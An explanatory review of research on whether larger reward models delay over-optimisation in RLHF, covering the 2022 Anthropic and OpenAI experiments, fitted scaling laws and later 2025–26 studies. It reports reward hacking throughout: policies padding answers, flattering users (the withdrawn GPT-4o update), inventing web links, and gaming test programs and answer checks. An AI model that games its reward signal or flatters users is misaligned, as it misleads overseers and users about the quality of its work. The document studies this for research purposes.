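# Do larger reward models resist over-optimisation better than smaller ones?

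## How a reward model is trained, and what happens when it is optimised too hard

A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, is a neural network that scores a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers use it in post-training, after the language model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more useful. Training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

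The reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want. When a language model is trained hard enough to raise that score, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving and eventually get worse. This failure is called over-optimisation. Since 2022 researchers have asked whether a larger reward model, one with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), delays the failure or makes it milder. A larger reward model also makes training more expensive, because it scores every answer the language model writes during the run.

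### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model starts with a language model writing two answers to the same prompt and a person picking the better one. Choosing between two answers is easier than scoring each out of ten, because people do not have to agree on what a seven means.

The reward model usually starts life as a language model too. Developers add an output that produces a single number for a whole answer, where the original network produced a prediction of the next word. To connect these numbers with people's choices they use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as the backbone of reward modelling (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

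P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 for answer A gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human choice. It is about 0.31 if the chosen answer was ahead by 1, and about 1.31 if it was behind by 1.

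The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The formula also assumes that one number per answer can capture what people prefer, which is doubtful. The RLHF Book notes that people's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular on complex material, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Preferences also have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one. Some error would therefore remain even with unlimited comparisons.

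### Two ways of applying pressure

The policy is the language model whose answers developers want to improve. They can raise the scores its answers get from the reward model by changing the policy's parameters, or by drawing many answers from it and keeping only the highest-scoring ones.

Reinforcement learning does the former. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting a fresh sample and making several rounds of small updates on it. When developers apply PPO to language models, they also train a network called the value model to estimate the expected score, and the algorithm reinforces answers that score above the estimate.

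*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and uses their average score as the expected score. If the group averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an answer scoring 1.2 is two standard deviations better than expected, so the update makes that answer more likely. The experiments used 64 answers per question.

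Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's parameters. It is crude but can work very well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, describes how the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions, outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning. The drawback is the compute required, since the policy must generate n answers for each one a user receives.

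### KL distance, the usual measure of pressure

To compare reward models fairly, researchers need to know how strongly a policy has been optimised against each one. Most measure this by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the trained policy and the starting policy. For each answer the trained policy writes, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL distance is the average of these logarithms, in units called nats. An unchanged policy has a distance of zero. If the starting policy gives an answer from a certain set one time in ten, and the trained policy gives only answers from that set, in the same relative proportions, the distance is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

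For best-of-n sampling there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL formula for best-of-n sampling follows from ranking answers by score. Each possible answer has a percentile u among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, whereas the best of n has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL distance is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·log u, over best-of-n answers. Because log u averages −1/n for these answers, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

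With n = 1,000, log n is 6.91 and the second term is 0.999, so the distance is about 5.9 nats. With n = 4, it is only 0.64 nats. OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically move about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. The number of samples best-of-n needs rises so quickly with distance that matching this would take 60,000 per prompt.

Researchers long treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The distance for this policy never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice in the n samples, which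 is a reasonable assumption for a paragraph of free text but not for a yes-or-no question.

A more serious limitation is that the same KL distance can represent different amounts of optimisation pressure under different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL distance than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or deterioration. A policy can change in ways that add KL distance without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. KL distance can fairly compare two reward models under the same optimisation method, but it should not be used to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n.

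### The over-optimisation curve

Detecting over-optimisation requires two scores for every answer. The proxy reward comes from the reward model that the policy is trained to maximise. The gold reward comes from whatever the experimenter accepts as the truth. Human judgement is the natural choice, but collecting it at every stage of many training runs costs too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, and later scored the policy's answers as it was optimised harder against those proxies.

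As KL distance increases, the proxy and gold rewards start at the same value and at first rise together. The gold reward then flattens, peaks and declines while the proxy reward keeps rising, so anyone who watched only the proxy reward would miss the decline. Gao and colleagues found this pattern under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and it was regular enough for them to fit equations to it.

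In a small example from their paper, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters chose the one it scored highest.

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
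| 100 | A tornado, full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy model picks the sponge from ten samples but the tornado from a hundred. The gold reward then recovers. Gao and colleagues warn that results for single questions are noisy like this, and that the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. In the last row, the gold model oddly scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows that the "truth" in these experiments is just another network's output.

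Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course that an over-optimised policy has improved on the proxy, including on prompts it has never seen. The problem is the proxy itself, as described by Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

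*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation for why the proxy reward works early in training but fails later. At first, a high proxy reward goes with better answers. Strong optimisation pressure then moves the policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on surface features. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting these scoring errors.

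Excessive length is the most familiar symptom of over-optimisation. Average users tend to prefer longer answers, which look thorough and trustworthy, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward length. The policy then writes longer answers whether or not there is more to say. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies in other experiments produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Length also distorted public rankings, and according to Lambert, the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench had to add corrections for it.

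Flattery is another symptom. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that agreed with almost anything users told it. The company withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the training included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal overpowered the main rewards. Benchmarks looked good and users in trial groups preferred the new version, although expert testers had remarked that it "felt off". Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model improved during training before it got worse, or got worse from the start.

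### Four measures of robustness

A reward model is robust if it can take a lot of optimisation pressure before the gold reward suffers. That loose idea covers four quantities that one can read off the curve:

- the KL distance at which the gold reward peaks, where further is better;
- the height of the peak above the starting policy's gold reward, which is the most that the reward model can deliver;
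- the rate at which the gold reward falls after the peak, for each further nat;
- the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given KL distance, which shows how misleading the score has become.

The gap between the proxy and gold rewards is meaningful only if both are on the same scale. Otherwise, a wide gap may reflect only a difference in units. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the proxy scores to fit the gold model's judgements on held-out comparisons.

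Developers commonly subtract a KL-distance penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward but left the gold reward at any given KL distance about the same, so its effect was much like that of stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward peaked higher.

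A late peak and a gentle decline are weak evidence that a reward model is better unless one also knows how high the gold reward went. For example, the gold reward might peak at 1.0 after 8 nats with one reward model and fall to 0.5 by 12 nats, while with another it climbs slowly to 0.5 at 15 nats and stays there. The second peaks later and declines less, but a developer who plans to stop at 8 nats would do far better with the first. In the extreme case, best-of-n sampling with a reward model that scored answers at random would show no decline at all, because the gold reward would, on average, never move.

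### Where learned rewards are still in use

By 2026 developers had replaced learned rewards with automatic checks for some tasks. In mathematics a program can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in coding it can run tests. *DeepSeekMath* trained reward models to score mathematical answers in 2024, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes mathematics and code as the usual domains for verifiable rewards, where a deterministic check is sufficient. Reward model size does not apply to these checks, because they have no learned parameters.

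Policies can also game automatic checks. Wang and colleagues observe that a check of the final answer does not assess how the policy reached it, so a policy can pass with lucky guesses or invented reasoning. Lambert describes models that exploit the test programs and grading tools instead of solving the task.

Most of what people ask of a language model cannot be checked this way. No program can certify that a letter of condolence is tactful or that medical advice suits the patient, so training for these tasks still uses learned rewards, which take several forms. The scalar reward model described above outputs only a number. A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that gives its verdict in text, sometimes after written reasoning. A verifier checks whether an answer meets each criterion in a written list, called a rubric. For a medical question, the criteria might include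 naming a dangerous drug interaction and advising the patient when to see a doctor. The training system then combines the verdicts into a single reward.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that rubric-guided, generative and programmatic rewards all matter in large-scale training. These types of reward can overlap. For example, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a rubric-based generative reward model to the training of software agents, where tests already exist, to encourage good working habits as well as working code. The judge had to be good at verification for this to help, but it did not have to be an expert programmer.

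Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but a judge still has to apply them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that medium-sized language models often struggle with complex instructions, so it trains the judge before using it. Several frontier models score each answer against the rubric, and the judge learns to reproduce their median verdict on every criterion. The rubric may also be flawed, and *RubricCraft* (2026) notes that its defects become the policy's target once it serves as a reward. Over-optimisation therefore remains a problem for these newer kinds of reward, and it is still unclear how large the model that applies them should be.

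Researchers disagree about whether larger reward models resist over-optimisation better. Some argue that, with the same data and the same policy, a reward model with more parameters lets the gold reward climb higher and fall more slowly. Others attribute the resistance to factors other than size, such as the training data or how the reward model evaluates a response, and argue that a small model with those advantages can match a large one without them. A third view is that resistance depends on the gap in ability between the policy and the reward model, so a reward model of any fixed size will fail once the policy becomes too capable for it.

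## The case that size protects: the two experiments of 2022

The claim that larger reward models resist over-optimisation goes back to April 2022, when Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mainly wanted to make a chat assistant useful and safe, but they also checked how far they could trust their reward models, and concluded that "larger preference models are more robust than smaller ones". In October of that year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy and the amount of data the same, and fitted equations to the results. The OpenAI runs are much better evidence than the Anthropic runs, which are suggestive at best, but they support a narrower claim than people sometimes take from them.

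### How Anthropic tested its reward models

Anthropic's comparisons came from crowdworkers who held open-ended conversations with language models and picked one of two replies at each turn. In helpfulness conversations, they picked the better reply. In "red-teaming" conversations, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one, and the reward model learned to score it lower. The dataset behind most of the experiments contained about 140,000 comparisons, and nearly all the replies in it came from models with 52 billion parameters (52B).

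According to Bai and colleagues, the rigorous way to test a reward model is to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare them. Because that is slow and expensive, they adapted the usual practice of setting aside part of the data for testing. They split their dataset of comparisons into two halves of about 70,000 each and trained a separate reward model on each half. The policy was trained to maximise the score from one, the "train" model. The other, the "test" model, scored the same policy's answers but had no influence on its training. The train model's score is the proxy reward, and the test model's score serves as the gold reward.

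Both kinds of reward model came in seven sizes, from 13 million parameters (13M) to 52 billion (52B), each about four times as large as the one below it. Every model was trained first to predict text, then on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on the crowdworkers' choices. The policies came in the same seven sizes.

The team did two sets of runs, each with seven policies ranging from 13M to 52B parameters. In the fixed set, all the policies trained against the same 52B train model. In the matched set, each policy trained against a train model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy, which gives 49 combinations of policy and test model in each set.

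The team trained all the policies with PPO and included a KL penalty in the reward, with a coefficient of 0.001. Since the KL distance typically stayed below 100 nats, the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward. It therefore did little to limit how far the policies moved, and the team suspected that it might be unnecessary. The team also limited each answer in these runs to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 128 in its other runs.

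### What the Anthropic runs found

In every case the train and test scores agreed closely early in training and then diverged, with the train model giving the higher score. In the first run shown, they agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues interpreted the divergence as over-optimisation, in which the policy had found answers that the train model overrated. The test model had learned from different comparisons and overrated them less. They attributed the problem to a lack of comparisons between two very good replies, on which the reward models were less accurate.

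The evidence about size comes from comparing the matched runs with the fixed ones. When scored by the 52B test model, policies trained against small reward models eventually performed poorly, while policies of the same sizes did better if trained against the 52B reward model.

In the same runs, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL distance for much of training, a regularity that Gao and colleagues later built on. A policy that gained one point of reward in the first nat would have gained two points by 4 nats and three by 9. Bai and colleagues offer an explanation based on small changes. The KL distance is at its minimum of zero at the starting policy, and near a minimum a quantity grows with the square of the change, so doubling a small change to the policy quadruples the KL distance. The reward is not at a maximum or minimum there, because nobody has yet optimised the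 policy for it, so doubling the change only doubles the gain in reward. The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL distance.

### How far they support the claim

The matched runs alone would prove little about reward models, because the policy and the reward model grow together. A 13M policy that ends badly with a 13M reward model may have done so because of its own size. The fixed runs partly address this, since each policy size appears in both sets with a different reward model. Also, when all the policies trained against the same reward model and the same model scored them, their reward rose along roughly parallel lines. Policy size made little difference to how much reward they gained for a given change in the square root of the KL distance.

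Bai and colleagues tested small reward models only with small policies, and never with a large one, the pairing that would save a developer money. Some of the small-policy runs also became unstable, and the researchers stopped them early. They thought the likely cause was that the reward models had been trained on replies from 52B models, so text from a much smaller model was out of distribution. This mismatch may explain some of the poor results for the smaller models.

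The choice of test model may also favour large train models. The 52B test model had the same architecture, size and earlier training as the 52B train model, and differed only in which crowdworker comparisons it had learned from. Bai and colleagues call the experiments "not conclusive" because train and test models may fail in the same places. Such shared failures would probably not affect all sizes equally. If the two 52B models share a weakness that a 13M model lacks, a policy that exploits it will keep its high score from the test model, whereas a policy that exploits a weakness peculiar to the 13M model will lose points at once. The runs don't show how large any such advantage is.

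The paper's examples suggest some failures that the train and test models could share. Crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. Both halves of the data reflected these choices, so a policy that learned to invent links could have scored well with both models. In a test using two replies handwritten by Anthropic researchers, the reward models also scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search.

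In an appendix, Bai and colleagues give another argument for the effect of size. They compared the scores that test models of every size gave to the policies after 200,000 training samples. The larger the test model, the more its scores differed between policies. They inferred that larger models were much better at telling policies apart, and therefore more robust.

This inference does not hold. No policy had trained against the test models, so the comparison cannot show how well they would resist optimisation. It shows that they discriminate better, which one would expect from their higher accuracy. Suppose people prefer one policy's answers to another's 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that predicts this rate will score the two policies about 1 point apart, while a weaker model that predicts only 55% will score them 0.2 points apart. The team subtracted each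 model's average score on a common set of answers before comparing models, but this shifts all of a model's scores by the same amount, so the difference in spread remains. A reward model that discriminates well may also be hard to exploit, but that needs a separate test.

The paper uses "robust" in yet another sense, to mean that large reward models were less sensitive to the mix of training data. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight in training, the error rate on helpfulness comparisons rose by 7.4% for the 13M model and by 1.5% for the 52B one. This result is useful for assembling a dataset, but it doesn't test whether a reward model holds up when a policy is optimised against it.

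The 32-token limit also restricts what the runs can show. It allows about two dozen English words, too few for the long, padded answers that are the most familiar symptom of over-optimisation, so a reward model with a strong bias towards length could have done little harm in these runs. It is hard to say whether a higher limit would have widened or narrowed the difference between large and small reward models, since that depends on whether large models are less biased towards length.

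The paper has one test with human judges, but it does not compare sizes. For the final version of its 52B assistant, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare copies saved at different points in training. The assistant improved a good deal, but the reward model significantly overestimated how much people would prefer the later copies. During training the assistant wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas with crowdworkers it wrote its whole side of the conversation. Rescoring the crowdworkers' actual conversations showed that this change explained a significant part of the overestimate but not all of it, so even a large reward model came to overrate the assistant trained on it.

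### OpenAI's controlled version

Gao and colleagues used the same policy, with 1.2 billion parameters, in all the runs that tested reward model size. This removed the main confound in the Anthropic design, because Bai and colleagues had scaled the policy with the reward model, a difference that Gao and colleagues note.

Their set-up followed that of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with human feedback to follow written instructions. The prompts covered a broad range of tasks, and both the policy and the reward models started from the GPT-3 family of language models. Before any optimisation, the policy learned from human demonstrations of good answers. It then wrote pairs of answers, and the 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The team used 90,000 to train the proxy reward models and the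 rest to check them. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, or from one four-hundredth to two and a half times the policy's size.

| | Bai and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Crowdworkers | A 6B reward model |
| Comparisons used for training | About 70,000 | 90,000 |
| Reward models optimised against | 13M to 52B | 3M to 3B |
| Policies in the runs on reward model size | 13M to 52B | 1.2B only |
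| Source of the gold reward | Reward models from the other half of the data | The same 6B reward model |
| Optimisation method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning and best-of-n |

The gold model's labels were also more consistent than human ones. The OpenAI team always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, however small the difference. They had tried choosing labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, which is closer to how people behave, but the results were noisier. Human labels are much less consistent, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The OpenAI experiment therefore shows the effect of size when labels are consistent, but not whether the effect is as regular when they are inconsistent.

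For reinforcement learning, the team used PPO without a KL penalty. For best-of-n, it calculated the whole curve from one pool of N answers ranked by proxy reward. If one draws n answers at random from the pool, the answer ranked i from the bottom has the highest proxy reward in the draw with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. With three answers and n = 2, this probability is two-thirds for the top answer, one-third for the middle one and zero for the bottom one. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives the expected gold reward for any n up to N, with much less noise than drawing fresh answers for each n.

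### The fitted laws

Following Bai and colleagues, Gao and colleagues measured distance by the square root of the KL distance, which they called d. They then looked for simple equations that would give the gold reward R as a function of d, with R set to zero for the starting policy. For best-of-n they arrived at

R = d(a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning at

R = d(a − b·log d)

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are numbers fitted to the data. The equations have no derivation behind them. The team found them by trying different forms on the curves from all its runs.

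In the best-of-n law, a is the initial rate at which the gold reward rises with d, and b determines how quickly that rise slows and reverses. If b were 0, the gold reward would rise linearly with d without limit. The reinforcement learning law is similar, but the amount it subtracts from a grows with the logarithm of d, and so builds up more slowly. At d = 1, which is a KL distance of 1 nat, the logarithm is zero, so R equals a whatever the value of b.

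Gao and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning law cannot be right close to the starting policy, because it gives the curve an infinite slope at zero. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the resulting curve predicted the gold reward substantially worse at larger distances. They also tried a power of d, but this adds another parameter to fit, and the best fits were close to a logarithm anyway.

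For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, and b fell. For reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on size, so the team could use a single value of a for every proxy and describe the differences between proxies with b alone, which again fell smoothly. The changes roughly followed the logarithm of the parameter count, so each tenfold increase in size lowered b by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in b as a smooth improvement in robustness.

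The smooth trend applies only above some minimum competence. The team also trained two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because they were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices and did not fit the trend. Leaving them out seems reasonable, since we can learn little about over-optimisation from a reward model that has learned almost nothing from its data.

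Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the law also fitted the new results well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker because they chose it after seeing all the data. They then checked it by fitting a and b to the early part of each curve and extrapolating to the rest.

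Both checks concern what happens as one optimises harder against a given reward model, and neither tests a prediction about reward models larger than those already studied. The regular decline in b with size describes the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and it has not been tested in a comparable way.

The laws also describe only the gold reward. The team tried to fit the proxy reward in the same way, without satisfactory results. A straight line looked right for best-of-n but fitted poorly, and for both methods the fitted curves underestimated the proxy reward at large KL distances. This limits the laws' practical use, because a developer can measure the proxy reward and the KL distance during a run but needs some gold rewards to find a and b.

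### Where the gold reward peaks

The laws make it possible to work out what a lower b is worth. A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d², and its slope is a − 2b·d. Setting this to zero puts the peak at

d* = a/(2b)

Substituting d* back into the law gives a peak height of a²/(4b). In KL distance, which is the square of d, the peak is at a²/(4b²). The caption of the paper's chart of predicted maximum gold rewards gives the formula a/(2b), but that is the peak's position in d, not its height.

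For reinforcement learning, R = a·d − b·d·log d, and its slope is a − b − b·log d. This is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

At that point the bracket in the law, a − b·log d, is equal to b, so the height of the peak is b·d*.

Because b appears inside an exponential, reducing it slightly moves the peak a long way. The next table shows this for a = 1 and four values of b. These illustrative values keep the arithmetic simple and are not the ones that Gao and colleagues fitted.

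| b | KL distance at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 7.4 nats | KL distance at which all the gain has gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 55 |
| 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 85 |
| 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.63 | 148 |
| 0.35 | 41.0 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 303 |

Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7.4 to about 20 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. Under this law, lowering b increases the peak's height, b·d*, whenever b is smaller than a, which is true whenever the peak lies beyond 1 nat. A developer who still stopped at 7.4 nats would also gain, with a gold reward of 1.63 instead of 1.36.

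The decline after the peak is gentler too. The slope of R against d is −b·log(d/d*). At four times the peak's KL distance, where d is twice d*, the gold reward in the example falls by about 0.03 per nat with b = 0.5 and about 0.015 with b = 0.4. The gold reward returns to its starting level at e², or about 7.4, times the peak's KL distance for any values of a and b.

Best-of-n benefits less in practice, because the number of samples it needs rises so steeply with distance. With a = 1 again and b = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, which requires about 1,400 samples per prompt. Lowering b to 0.15 moves the peak to 11.1 nats, which requires about 180,000. Hardly anyone would draw that many, so the practical gain is at the original 1,400 samples, where the gold reward rises from 1.25 to 1.56.

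The table also shows that equal reductions in b bring larger and larger gains. If each tenfold increase in reward model size reduced b by another 0.05, the KL distance at the peak would grow by more than half at the first step and would double at the third. After enough steps b would reach zero, and the gold reward would never peak. It would be rash to expect this of a reward model trained on human choices. It is less implausible in the OpenAI set-up, where the gold reward comes from a 6-billion-parameter network that a large enough proxy with enough labels could in principle copy.

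### What the synthetic truth leaves out

In the version of their paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, Gao and colleagues state that their method can give only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The original version from October 2022 mentioned only that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. The 3-billion-parameter proxy was half the size of the gold model and came from the same family, so the two may have made many of the same mistakes. In this experiment, answers that exploit a shared mistake count as good.

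The Anthropic runs have a similar weakness. In both experiments a large reward model served as the ground truth, and the proxies closest to it in size did best. Some of the apparent protection could therefore come from the proxies' similarity to the model that scored them. This objection is weaker for the small proxies in the OpenAI results. A proxy with 30 million parameters is two hundred times smaller than the gold model, so similarity seems unlikely to explain why it does better than one with 3 million. The objection is strongest for the largest proxies, which are also closest in size to what a developer would use.

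A larger omission is the gap between what people choose and what they want. In a summary of the work on an online forum, Gao and colleagues explained that their set-up measures only the loss from using a learned reward model in place of the labels' true source. It does not measure the mismatch between labels and human intentions, which they thought might plausibly be most of the problem. If labellers reward confident mistakes, a larger reward model will learn to reward them more faithfully, and the fitted laws would not capture this failure.

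The experiment also covers a limited range of conditions. All the reported runs use the InstructGPT set-up, although the team mentions seeing similar-looking curves with WebGPT. The PPO settings were mostly defaults, and Gao and colleagues say that other settings might produce different trends. These limitations are ordinary for a study of this kind and do not undermine its main result. With the policy, data and optimisation method held constant, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and those rewards declined more slowly, across a thousandfold range of proxy sizes. Bai and colleagues had asserted the same, but their design could not isolate the effect of size.

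### From reward models to oversight in general

Some writers on AI safety see the OpenAI experiment as an early example of oversight that improves with computing power. They argue that safety methods should improve this way because the abilities of AI systems do. Training against a reward model appears to qualify, since a larger reward model takes more computing power to run and takes longer to fail.

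Neither research team went that far. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating their results, because the policies they studied were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but future ones might be. Bai and colleagues ask whether techniques like theirs will still apply as AI models become more capable. The lesson also assumes that the extra computing power goes to the reward model. A developer with a larger budget usually trains a larger policy as well, but the runs behind the fitted laws kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues briefly compared two policy sizes and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

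The compute that larger reward models need is another reason for caution. If b falls by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, each such reduction also requires roughly ten times as much compute to score an answer. Gao and colleagues also found that more comparisons improved the gold reward, so increasing size was not a developer's only option.

The OpenAI result has nonetheless become the standard account. In his course on RLHF, Lambert calls the paper seminal and summarises it as showing that larger proxies "turn over later and more gently". He adds that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL distance as best-of-n, and that the decline under reinforcement learning was much harsher for small reward models. He presents the Anthropic paper's two 52B reward models, one for training and one for testing, as a way to measure over-optimisation, not as evidence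 about size.

Both experiments are early work in the field. They used only scalar reward models, and their policies wrote single replies to chat messages and instructions. Apart from the gold model, the largest reward model in the OpenAI runs had 3 billion parameters. Anthropic's largest had 52 billion, but in the matched runs only the 52B policy trained against a reward model of that size. No policy in either experiment was larger than 52B.

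## What happened when larger reward models were tried in 2025 and 2026

Since the 2022 experiments, researchers have trained policies against scalar reward models with up to 200 billion parameters, judges that give written verdicts, and rubric-based verifiers. The larger or stronger reward model usually produced the better policy. It is harder to tell how much it delayed or reduced over-optimisation, because some teams mainly wanted a good policy and did not track the gold reward through its peak and decline.

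### Scalar reward models from 7B to 200B

An early comparison found only a small benefit from a larger reward model. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained GLM reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same data, then used each to train the same 9-billion-parameter GLM policy. The data included preferences between chat answers and labels marking mathematics and programming solutions as right or wrong.

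The table gives the policy's average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Before reinforcement learning it scored 50.7.

| Algorithm | Answers sampled per prompt | With the 9B reward model | With the 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The 32B reward model added 1.2 to 1.6 points over the smaller one when the policy generated four answers per prompt, and about half as much when it generated sixteen. A developer with the smaller reward model could therefore make up much of the difference by sampling more. The gains were also much smaller than those from using the same reward models to pick the best of several answers.

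The policy trained with the 32B reward model had clearly worse chat quality than the one trained with the 9B model when Hou and colleagues tested both on AlignBench, a benchmark of open-ended questions in Chinese. They suggest that the 32B reward model overfitted noise in the preference data, though they did not test this. The explanation is plausible because human labels contain inconsistencies that OpenAI's experiment excluded by design. The team also compared policies of different sizes and found that larger ones gained less from training, whether the reward model had 32B or 200B parameters.

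A year later, NVIDIA tried a wider range of sizes while building general-purpose reasoning models (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*). After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the team applied several stages of reinforcement learning, the first based on human preferences. To choose a reward model for this first stage, the team trained four, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all starting from Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open models from Alibaba.

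The training data contained 82,000 comparisons, about 46,000 of them from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The team generated more by asking a weaker language model the real question and a stronger one a slightly off-topic version of it. The weaker model's answer was labelled as the better one, so a reward model could not succeed just by recognising the stronger model's writing.

The team tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two prepared answers the higher score. The overall score is the average of four categories. "Chat Hard" was the hardest category for all four models.

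| Reward model | RewardBench overall | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 91.98 | 85.09 |
| 14B | 93.22 | 87.72 |
| 32B | 93.56 | 89.04 |
| 72B | 95.15 | 89.69 |

A tenfold increase in size reduced the error rate from 8.0% to 4.9%. To test how the reward models held up under optimisation pressure, which the error rate does not measure, Wang and colleagues used each one to train the same policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B. This policy already had extensive training in mathematics and programming.

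The trained policies were scored on ArenaHard, where a language model compares answers to difficult user requests. ArenaHard has an optional correction, style control, that tries to remove the effect of length and formatting. With style control on, the policy trained against the 72B reward model scored highest. The policy trained against the 7B model scored substantially better with style control off than with it on, which means that much of its apparent improvement came from length and formatting.

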